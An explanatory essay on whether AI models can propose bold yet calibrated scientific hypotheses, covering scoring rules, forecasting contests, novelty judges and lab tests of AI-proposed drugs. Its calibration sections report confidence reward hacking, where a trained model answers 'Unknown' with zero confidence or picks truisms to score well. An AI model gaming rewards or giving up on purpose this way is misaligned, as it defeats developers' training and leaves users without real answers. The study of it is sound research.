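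The argument that hallucinations are conjectures is right about their content, since the receptor hypothesis is the same claim whether an assistant states it as fact or as a long shot. Training a model not to hallucinate therefore makes it less inventive if it stops proposing such hypotheses, but not if the training only corrects how confidently it states them.

Most hallucinations would make poor conjectures. Checking an invented birthday, for example, would teach a scientist nothing useful. Models also often hallucinate by following familiar patterns, so their mistakes aren't necessarily inventive.

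Hallucinated evidence does more damage, because it makes a conjecture look more probable than it is. Suppose the assistant supports the receptor hypothesis with an invented study, and the pharmacologist raises her estimate of its probability from 5% to 30%. She should spend at most 5% of what confirmation would be worth on a conclusive test, but she would now be willing to spend up to 30%. Accuracy about the supporting facts therefore matters even more when a model proposes bold hypotheses.

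### Drafting and checking

A model that must produce a finished answer in one step can reduce its mistakes by avoiding unfamiliar ideas. If a separate step checks the draft, the model can try unfamiliar ideas without passing every mistake on to the user. This may be why chain of verification and contrasting layers had opposite effects. Chain of verification lets the model finish a draft before questioning it, whereas contrasting layers changes the choice of each word as the model writes. Banerjee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

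Separating drafting from checking helps more when the checker is accurate. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are worth testing, and a checker passes 18 of those 20. If it also passes 5% of the 980 bad ones, the laboratory receives 49 bad hypotheses with the 18 good ones, so 27% are good. If it instead passes 74% of the bad ones, the rate in Ho and colleagues' experiment, the laboratory receives about 725 of them and only 2.4% are good, so free drafting would mostly create extra work.

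A checker is more useful if it has evidence that the drafting model lacked. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* describes POPPER, a system whose agents work out what a hypothesis implies and run tests that could refute it. The tests can use existing data or new procedures. In six fields, including biology and economics, POPPER detected true hypotheses well while keeping false positives within a strict limit. Unlike a model that answers "Uncertain", such a system can gather more evidence when the first test is inconclusive.

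Even so, a test on existing data can mislead. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) describes a false positive from POPPER, in which an agent might mistake a statistical link between a genetic variant and a gene's activity for evidence that the gene matters. The paper proposes that an agent's result count as complete only when it includes the agent's best attempt to refute it. It also recommends that agents design new experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations, because reanalysing the same data may only repeat the error.

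The checker also should not reject every hypothesis that is probably false, because that would remove the receptor hypothesis and restore the trade-off that free drafting was meant to avoid. It should confirm that the receptor exists, that the cited studies are real and that no earlier experiment has refuted the idea. It should also identify which result would refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis passes these checks but has only a 5% probability of being true, it should be kept and labeled a long shot, and the laboratory can decide whether the test is worth its cost.

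## Can a model propose bold ideas and still be calibrated?

The receptor hypothesis rules out the same results whether a model gives it a 5% or a 95% chance of being true. A model can therefore propose a bold hypothesis and express its caution in the probability it assigns.

Training a model to be both bold and calibrated is difficult. A model that chooses its own claims can become perfectly calibrated by choosing only claims that nobody would doubt. And a model that is calibrated on quiz questions may not be calibrated on new hypotheses.

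### What a complete answer contains

A complete answer to the pharmacologist would have four parts:

- The claim is that the compound lowers C-reactive protein by at least 30% within two weeks by blocking the interleukin-6 receptor.
- Its probability is 5%.
- It would be false if the protein fell by less than 30% in two weeks in patients whose blood contained enough of the compound.
- The cheapest useful test is a few days of laboratory work to see whether the compound binds to the receptor at all, which has a 15% chance of a positive result.

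Without the probability, the pharmacologist might mistake a long shot for an established result. A supporter could also later describe a 10% fall as a partial success if the refuting observation were left out. The binding test could save the cost of a trial, because the hypothesis can't be true unless the compound binds. The compound has an 85% chance of not binding, in which case the laboratory can drop the idea within a week. If it does bind, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.05/0.15, or about 33%, which might justify a trial.

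The pharmacologist can also check the two probabilities against each other. If the assistant gave the hypothesis 5% but binding only 2%, the estimates would be inconsistent.

### Why honest reporting scores best

A developer who wants honest probabilities needs a score that a model can't improve by exaggerating or playing safe. A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a model gives a claim probability q, its loss is (1 − q)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false. A model that really believes the probability is p then has an expected loss of

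p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Stating a different number changes only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. If the model believes a conjecture is 20% likely, stating 20% gives an expected loss of 0.16. Stating 50% raises the loss to 0.25, and stating 90% raises it to 0.65. Cautiously stating 0% also raises the loss, to 0.20.

Some rules that look reasonable don't have this property. If the loss were the distance between q and the outcome, a model with a belief of 20% would have an expected loss of 0.32 if it reported 20%, but only 0.20 if it reported 0%. Training on that rule would teach a model to report 0% for every unlikely hypothesis.

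### The truism loophole

An honest forecaster still has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which depends only on the claim. The loss is about 0.01 for a truism that is 99% likely and 0.16 for a conjecture that is 20% likely. This difference doesn't matter when someone else sets the questions, because every forecaster faces the same ones. But a model that picks its own claims can cut its expected loss to about a sixteenth, without being any less honest, by replacing the conjecture with the truism.

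An assistant could also avoid any penalty by proposing an obvious falsehood, such as that the compound turns patients green, and giving it a probability of 0%. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a small Qwen model learned a similar trick, which they call confidence reward hacking. After they trained it on mathematics and reading questions using the Brier score alone, it answered no more than 0.03% of the questions in any test set correctly. In some cases it just answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When they rewarded only right answers instead, the model got 95% of the easiest mathematics problems right.

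Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed a remedy for questions with known answers. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives the model one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss. They proved that a model does best under this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is p, a calibrated answer earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average.

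On a quiz question, that is what a developer wants. On an open research question, the answer most likely to be right is a truism, so RLCR closes one end of the loophole and leaves the other open:

| Claim | Probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammation involves many signals | 99% | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| The compound affects inflammation | 90% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
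| The compound lowers the protein | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Receptor hypothesis | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The compound turns patients green | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The balance between the two parts of the reward also matters. If a developer doubles the Brier term, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right scores 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so a model does better by giving up on any question it will probably get wrong. When Tan and colleagues tried this on one set of reading questions, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The model had learned to stop trying on the questions it was least sure about, which are also the ones that lead to bold conjectures.

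To prevent this, Tan and colleagues require that a calibrated answer's expected reward rise with its probability of being right. They show that the rewards that meet this requirement include the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers, averaged over many confidence thresholds. A model that states 20% confidence is in effect answering under every threshold below 20% and abstaining under every threshold above it. RLCR is the special case in which low thresholds count more than high ones.

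But any reward that rises with the probability of being right will favour truisms if the model can choose what to claim. A developer can instead train calibration on claims the model did not choose, such as hypotheses from published studies. The choice of hypothesis then needs a separate reward, perhaps one that compares the results with what a panel of experts expected.

### Training a model to state its confidence

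Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then gave the model six other tests, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

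| | Accuracy on trained task | Calibration error on trained task | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all the model's miscalibration on the trained task and lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers just told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

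On unfamiliar tests, RLCR's stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. If claims rated at 5% were off by that much, about a quarter of them might be true. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so a laboratory that asked for rival explanations might get probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) addresses a related problem by training models to reason about a distribution of answers instead of a single one.

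Other follow-ups look inside the model for better information about confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states while it is still reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training made the model state much lower confidence in its wrong answers. The paper argues that the model already had a weak signal of whether it was right, and that training made it better at turning this signal into a stated number. If so, calibration training may help little with a new hypothesis for which the model has no such signal.

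### From quiz questions to hypotheses

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypotheses taken from real biological data. One type of hypothesis was that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment they hid from the model. They built 96,000 training examples across three fields and a test set of 2,000 hypotheses for each field. Half of the hypotheses were true by design.

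Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol rated the true one higher about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, so their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. This may be partly because half the hypotheses were true, which is an artificial proportion. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

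Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on the hypotheses using proper scoring rules. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and rated the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time. When they trained it on two fields and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to pick out true hypotheses did not. They suspect the calibration carried over partly because all three fields had the same share of true hypotheses.

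Calibration is of little use to a laboratory if the model's probabilities don't separate likely conjectures from unlikely ones. Suppose a model gives every conjecture a 5% chance of being true, and 5% of them are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the laboratory decide which conjectures to test first.

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *SciPredict*. They asked models and human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%, but the experts could better tell which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result was hard to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was easy. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated.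 The study tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced. Igoe and colleagues' results also suggest that models can learn to do better, at least in fields with thousands of past results to train on.

Good probabilities can also help in choosing a test. Igoe and colleagues also gave models a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments. When they asked a model which experiment to run first, even the best choices averaged only 0.062 bits of information, compared with 0.023 bits for a random choice. When a program used their trained model's probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative, the average rose to 0.155 bits. The trained model did no better than the others when asked directly, so the benefit came from the calculation. The program treated all experiments as equally expensive, so it would also have to consider costs to find the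 cheapest useful one.

### Forecasting contests

AI systems are now very good at estimating probabilities for questions about current events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier they had won by 20 points.

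The points compare, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap is like giving the true outcome 49% when the professionals gave it 60%, and a 0.26-point gap is like giving it 59.8%. Human professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the result applies to the strongest bots, not typical ones.

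The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about the people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits its own comparison is small. It also cites the professionals' large victories on Metaculus, but the two most recent contests there were close. Its more serious objection is that an AI can do well by following market prices. An AI would have no such price to follow when judging a hypothesis about an untested compound.

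In these contests the organisers choose the questions, so a bot can't improve its score with truisms. But the questions are easier to research than most hypotheses, because forecasters can look up the news and how often similar events have happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that skill at ordinary forecasts may not extend to conditional ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and the experts Alexander consulted think they still trail the best human forecasters. The receptor hypothesis is both conditional (if patients take the compound, the protein will fall) and causal. The Metaculus result shows that AI systems can learn to state useful probabilities on open questions, but it is therefore only indirect evidence about scientific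 conjectures.

### Checking small probabilities

Testing whether a model's 5% claims are true 5% of the time takes many results. Suppose an assistant offers 20 independent conjectures at 5% each and all of them fail. This would happen 36% of the time if the assistant were calibrated and 82% of the time if only 1% of its conjectures were true, so the failures hardly distinguish the two cases. A hundred failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, because they would happen 0.6% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. But few laboratories can run a hundred tests of long shots, and measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800.

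A single success is also weak evidence about calibration. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Even if forecasters are calibrated, one in twenty of the events they give a 5% chance should happen. Alexander also reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is stronger evidence of poor calibration.

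Developers can get more results by pooling predictions from many laboratories, or by using completed experiments that are hidden from the model, as Igoe and colleagues did. The assistant can also forecast early steps, such as whether the compound binds. The binding test would take only days, and a few hundred binding forecasts would be much easier to check than a few hundred forecasts about clinical trials. Bad binding forecasts would be a reason to distrust the assistant's 5% for the full hypothesis, though good ones would not prove it right.

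The scoring rule also affects how heavily a model is penalized for misstating small probabilities. If a model states 1% for claims that are true 5% of the time, its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0016, or about 3%, but a laboratory that believed the 1% would undervalue testing those claims by a factor of five. The same mistake raises the expected loss by 21% under a logarithmic rule, which assigns a loss of −ln q to a true claim and −ln(1 − q) to a false one, where q is the stated probability. Because these penalties have no upper limit, they can overwhelm the reward for being right and encourage a model to give up. Tan and colleagues found that a scaled-down logarithmic term avoided this problem, and they suggest keeping stated probabilities between about 0.5% and 99.5%. That range would still include most hypotheses worth testing.

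They leave open what a model should do when it lacks the information to answer. It could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with a confidence near zero. Saying "not enough information" is usually more helpful for a factual question. For a research question it is another truism, and a guess labelled as low-confidence at least gives the scientist something to test.

### Popper's objection

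Popper denied that a theory's probability measures its worth. His objection applies to training rewards, because a reward of p², where p is the probability that a claim is true, encourages a model to say little.

But a stated probability can serve as the p in p × V > c, the rule for deciding whether to run a test, without being a measure of worth. A scientist who objects to giving a theory any probability can ask only for the chance that the compound will bind to the receptor, which is a forecast of one test result.

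A single probability leaves out some information, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. One hypothesis might have a probability of 5% because many experiments count against it, and another because nobody has tested it. One cheap experiment could raise the second to 50% but would barely change the first. An assistant should therefore briefly explain the basis for its estimate.

### How people read the numbers

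An accurate probability doesn't help readers who ignore or misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and showed them answers with confidence labels such as "85%" or "30%". Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source the chatbot cited. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

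Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw answers to gardening, mathematical or medical questions. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources, and others came with nothing. These additions slightly changed how people first judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

Verbal hedges can also have the wrong effect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes it as well established that hedged wording lowers people's trust and that confident wording raises it even when the answer is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer of an AI's answers without improving their own accuracy. They trusted all the answers a little less, including the correct ones. A scientist who reacted this way to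 "this is a long shot" might skip the hypotheses most worth testing.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that an AI's observed accuracy influences people more than its stated confidence. An assistant could therefore show its record beside each estimate: "I have rated 200 tested claims at about 5%, and 11 of them were true." This would also make clear that the 5% is the chance that the whole claim is true.

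The people in Warren and colleagues' experiment judged everyday answers, while a scientist choosing experiments has more reason to think about the number and can use it in a calculation. The rest of the answer is also useful without the number, because a pharmacologist who ignores the 5% can still run the binding test before paying for a trial.

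## How can one tell a good bold idea from one that only sounds novel?

A laboratory with a hundred proposals and money for five tests has to choose before it has any results. An improbable hypothesis may be a real insight or just an unusual combination of words, and the two can look equally original in a written proposal. The easiest way to choose is to ask a person or another model for an opinion. Developers can also give a model only old literature and check whether its ideas resemble papers published later. Carrying out an idea is the most informative check, but it can take a researcher a hundred hours.

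### Asking a language model

An LLM judge can rate an idea in seconds, and many systems that generate research ideas use one to measure novelty. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how far developers can trust these ratings, using papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The novel ideas came from accepted papers that were rated in the top 10% of their research area and whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers that were rated in the bottom 10% and whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised.

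The pools held 154 and 145 ideas, according to *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a paper by a team that includes several researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The team added 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received only the name of a research area and a request for a novel idea. They assumed that each was less novel than the human idea they paired it with. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written each idea. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30, including 25 pairs that the best LLM judge had got wrong.

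Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, then acted as judges. One prompt stated that reviewers at a top conference had found only one of two ideas novel, and the models had to pick that one. Another didn't mention reviewers, and the models just had to pick the novel idea. On pairs of human and AI ideas, leaving out the reviewers cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Ties counted as errors, so a score below 50% isn't always worse than guessing. But GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and for each of those pairs at least one of its two verdicts must have been wrong.

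But when people had written both ideas, the same change moved Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. A developer who tested both judges on human papers would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was steadier and then used it on AI ideas, where it was much less steady.

Giving the judges five abstracts of related work improved accuracy for only some models, and by at most 16 points. In one case, a judge had correctly labelled an idea novel because it combined two concepts, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Two specialised novelty checkers also did worse than the cheapest simple prompt, despite costing up to 32 times as much.

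These problems affect claims that one system has more original ideas than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, changing the prompt alone reversed or altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. A reported 20-point gain in novelty could therefore come entirely from the wording of the prompt.

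Some judges can still separate extreme cases. Claude Opus 4.6 used the team's standard prompt to sort single ideas into novel and not novel, and it scored a macro-F1 of 88.9 out of 100 on the set that included AI ideas. Macro-F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives each category equal weight.

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, asked models to make finer distinctions in novelty. They collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, keeping only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed about novelty. They converted the reviewers' ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven models, including o3 and GPT-5, rated 277 of the ideas after reading abstracts of related work.

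Fifteen of the 277 ideas had the lowest rating, and no model identified any of them. The models mostly answered 3 or 4. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100. GPT-5 and o3 had the smallest average error of the models, at 0.93 points, but answering 3 every time would have reduced it to 0.86.

The models' explanations were much better than the scores they gave. GPT-5 made about 90% of the points that reviewers made about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new, and it invented very little. A scientist may therefore learn more from a model's comparison with earlier work than from its score.

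Both benchmarks use machine-learning papers and treat reviewers' opinions as the right answer. Bao and colleagues covered many more fields and also found that LLM judges matched scientists' ratings poorly. Even perfect novelty ratings would not show whether an idea was true or testable.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) judged ideas by later research instead of opinions. Two systems, both running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, each proposed 100 ideas on ten topics in AI. One was a simplified version of ResearchAgent, which read papers from before June 2023 before proposing ideas. The other received only the topic's name.

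Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. A program turned each idea and paper into an embedding, and a paper counted as a match if its similarity to the idea was at least 0.96. This sounds strict, but the program gave AI texts similarities of roughly 0.91 to 0.98 even when they had little in common beyond their field. Each matching paper received a score of

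0.6c + 0.4v,

where c is its citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper in the collection has 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea's score was that of its best match, or zero if it had none. Suppose an idea matches a conference paper with c = 0.05 and another paper, published elsewhere, with c = 0.3. The two papers score 0.43 and 0.18, so the idea scores 0.43.

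ResearchAgent's ideas scored much higher on average than those of the system that had read nothing, 0.297 against 0.119. About 81% of ResearchAgent's ideas matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the other system's. But an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two sets almost equal in overall quality, and rated the other system's ideas as more novel.

For ResearchAgent's ideas, the hindsight score correlated weakly with the judge's ratings for novelty (−0.29), impact (−0.22) and feasibility (+0.25). The correlation with novelty accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ideas' rankings. For the other system's ideas, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

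Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that sound novel. For example, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning multi-agent systems, but the proposal was too vague to match any paper. It gave 7.33 to a specific idea for making image generators more efficient, which closely resembled a paper published later.

But a perfect novelty judge would also produce a negative correlation. A very original idea differs greatly from what other researchers are doing, so it is less likely to resemble the papers they publish in the next two and a half years. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conformity and may undervalue ideas that open a new direction. In the 1930s, it would probably have given continental drift a low score, since few geophysicists were publishing anything similar. The method measures how well a model predicts where a field is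 going, which is useful for finding promising cautious ideas but can penalise bold ones.

For a typical idea, the score mostly shows that a similar paper later appeared at a leading conference, because such a paper gets 0.4 even with almost no citations, and ResearchAgent's median score was 0.403. A match also doesn't show that the idea was correct, since the later paper might have tested it and found that it failed.

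Llama-3.3-70B was also trained on text up to December 2023, six months after the cutoff, so its training data may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. This gap makes the problem worse, though Jiang treats it as a safety margin. One of the model's most successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that appeared in August 2023. The gap makes the match rates less impressive, but it does not by itself explain why ResearchAgent did better, because both systems used the same model.

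Using an unpublished result avoids much of this problem. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of Google's hypothesis-generating system. Microbiologists had discovered how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between bacterial species, but had not yet published it. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked for an explanation. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed, that these pieces of DNA use the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. The result is impressive, but it covers only one question, which the researchers chose knowing that it had an interesting answer. Igoe and colleagues' hidden drug experiments allow the same kind of check on thousands of claims, though those researchers, not the models, wrote the claims.

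### Carrying the ideas out

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University reported that reviewers found an AI system's research ideas more novel than those of human experts. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The finding became well known, but the reviewers were judging proposals that nobody had yet tried.

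Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose topics they knew and received randomly assigned ideas within those topics, without being told the source. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Another 58 experts, also unaware of the source of the ideas, reviewed the papers and code. The scores below are on a scale from 1 to 10.

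| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas. Even the AI ideas' novelty score fell by about a point, although the methods had not changed. The AI ideas finished below the human ones on every measure, but with so few projects these final differences could be due to chance. It is much clearer that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores.

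This is partly because reviewers of the original proposals often assumed the methods would work. One wrote that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and also noticed weak comparisons, high computing costs and missing analysis. Six of the AI ideas had included plans for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers replaced these with automatic evaluations to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

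A low average would not necessarily count against bold ideas, because most long shots fail. But if the AI ideas had been long shots with a few great successes, their overall scores should have varied widely. They varied slightly less than the scores for human ideas, with a standard deviation of 1.46 compared with 1.59. That suggests the reviewers had overrated ordinary ideas, though 24 projects are too few to rule out rare successes.

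Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how good those models' ideas are. Its findings about evaluation are more likely to still apply. Most correlations between scores before and after execution were weak, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them. A team that picked ideas by expert excitement alone could have done worse than one that picked at random.

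### Proposals in the laboratory

Biologists have tested some AI proposals on living cells. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, from the non-profit FutureHouse, that looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. After reading 151 papers, the system proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye engulf more debris, then suggested 30 drugs that might do this.

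| System and task | Who chose the candidates | Number tested | Result in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | Oncologists, from the system's 30 top-ranked proposals | 5 | 3 inhibited cancer cells |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | Experts, from the system's ranked list | 3 | 1 inhibited cancer cells |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Experts, from the top-ranked proposals | 3 | 2 reduced fibrosis |
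| Robin, first round | An LLM judge's ranking | 5 | Y-27632 increased engulfing |
| Robin, second round | The team, from new proposals based on the first results | 10 | Ripasudil increased engulfing most |

The three successful predictions in Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test were less risky than they might seem. One of the drugs, binimetinib, was already an approved cancer treatment, and doctors had tried it with limited success on leukaemia patients whose disease had returned, so it is not very surprising that it inhibits leukaemia cells in a dish. Co-Scientist's bolder suggestion was to give it to patients who had not yet had other treatment, which cannot be tested on cells in a dish.

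For the next test, the researchers asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia even in a laboratory, and only KIRA6 worked. The success rate fell from three in five to one in three. Bolder proposals should fail more often, but the samples are far too small to confirm that pattern. KIRA6 affected one type of leukaemia cell at about an eighteenth of the concentration needed to affect non-cancerous control cells. It affected two other types only at a higher concentration than the control cells needed, so it could harm healthy cells before it stopped those cancers.

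Robin's best-known proposal, using ripasudil to treat dry macular degeneration, was a fairly short step from existing knowledge. One paper in its literature search had reported that Y-27632, a drug in the same class, helps weak retinal cells to engulf material. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil for glaucoma, another eye disease. FutureHouse's team believes that nobody had suggested this class of drugs for dry macular degeneration. But according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team accepts that the discovery is not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016.

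The later version of the study, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues' *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2026), also reports success in cells with KL001, a compound that acts on their internal clock. This idea was bolder, since the team wrote in a May 2026 update to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues' *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that it knew of no earlier proposal to treat the disease that way. Most of the hypotheses that the two systems' developers tested were simpler, and Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes them as largely a matter of "this drug will work for that".

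The estimated size of ripasudil's effect depended heavily on who analysed the data. In the 2025 study, Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase in engulfing, while a human analysis found only a 1.75-fold increase. Another account, *put the lab in the loop*, gives 1.89-fold for Robin and the same 1.75-fold for the human analysis. Both analyses found an effect, but a system that proposes a hypothesis should not be the only one to analyse the test results.

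We can't tell from the table what share of either system's proposals are true. Co-Scientist's candidates had passed an automatic ranking and a selection by experts, so their success depended on those steps as well as on the original proposals. For Robin, even the number tested is unclear, since Rodriques and colleagues give ten for the first round and Ghareeb and colleagues give five. Neither team tested a random sample of the lower-ranked candidates, so we don't know whether the rankings helped. A laboratory could find out by testing the top ten candidates and ten chosen at random from the rest.

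### A scorecard for a model's disposition

Suppose a developer compares three models. Each receives the same 40 research questions ten times, and every answer must include a hypothesis, the probability that it is true and a result that would refute it. Experts who don't know which model wrote each hypothesis estimate how likely it is to be true. The developer then tests a random sample of the hypotheses, or checks them against experimental results the models haven't seen. Finally, the developer repeats the questions with a warning that every wrong hypothesis will lead to a costly failed trial. All the numbers below are invented.

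| | Timid model | Reckless model | Well-judged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in content: average probability given by experts | 93% | 4% | 20% |
| Precision: share that turn out to be true | 94% | 3% | 22% |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 94% | 70% | 21% |
| Calibration: gap between confidence and precision | 0 points | 67 points | 1 point |
| Spread: effective number of ideas in ten answers | 1.5 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
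| Average probability given by experts after the warning | 95% | 4% | 50% |
| Model's confidence in the receptor hypothesis, before and after the warning | 5%, then 1% | 70%, then 70% | 5%, then 5% |

The timid model has the best precision and calibration, so a developer who looked only at those would choose it. But the experts already thought its hypotheses were 93% likely, so most of its successes would teach them little. The model also gives nearly the same answer every time.

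To calculate the effective number of ideas, the developer groups the ten answers by idea, squares each idea's share of the answers, adds the squares and divides 1 by the sum. If eight answers give the same idea and each of the other two gives a unique one, the result is 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. A high number alone doesn't show that the ideas are good, because a program that strung scientific terms together at random would also score well. The reckless model has the widest spread, but only 3% of its ideas are true.

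Those ideas might still be worth testing. If a true one is worth 100 and a test costs 2, the expected gain is 0.03 × 100 − 2, or +1. The greater danger is the model's overconfidence. A laboratory that believed the stated 70% would be willing to pay up to 70 for a test worth at most 3. Training the model to state lower probabilities would fix this without changing its ideas. The timid model's probabilities are already accurate, so it needs different ideas.

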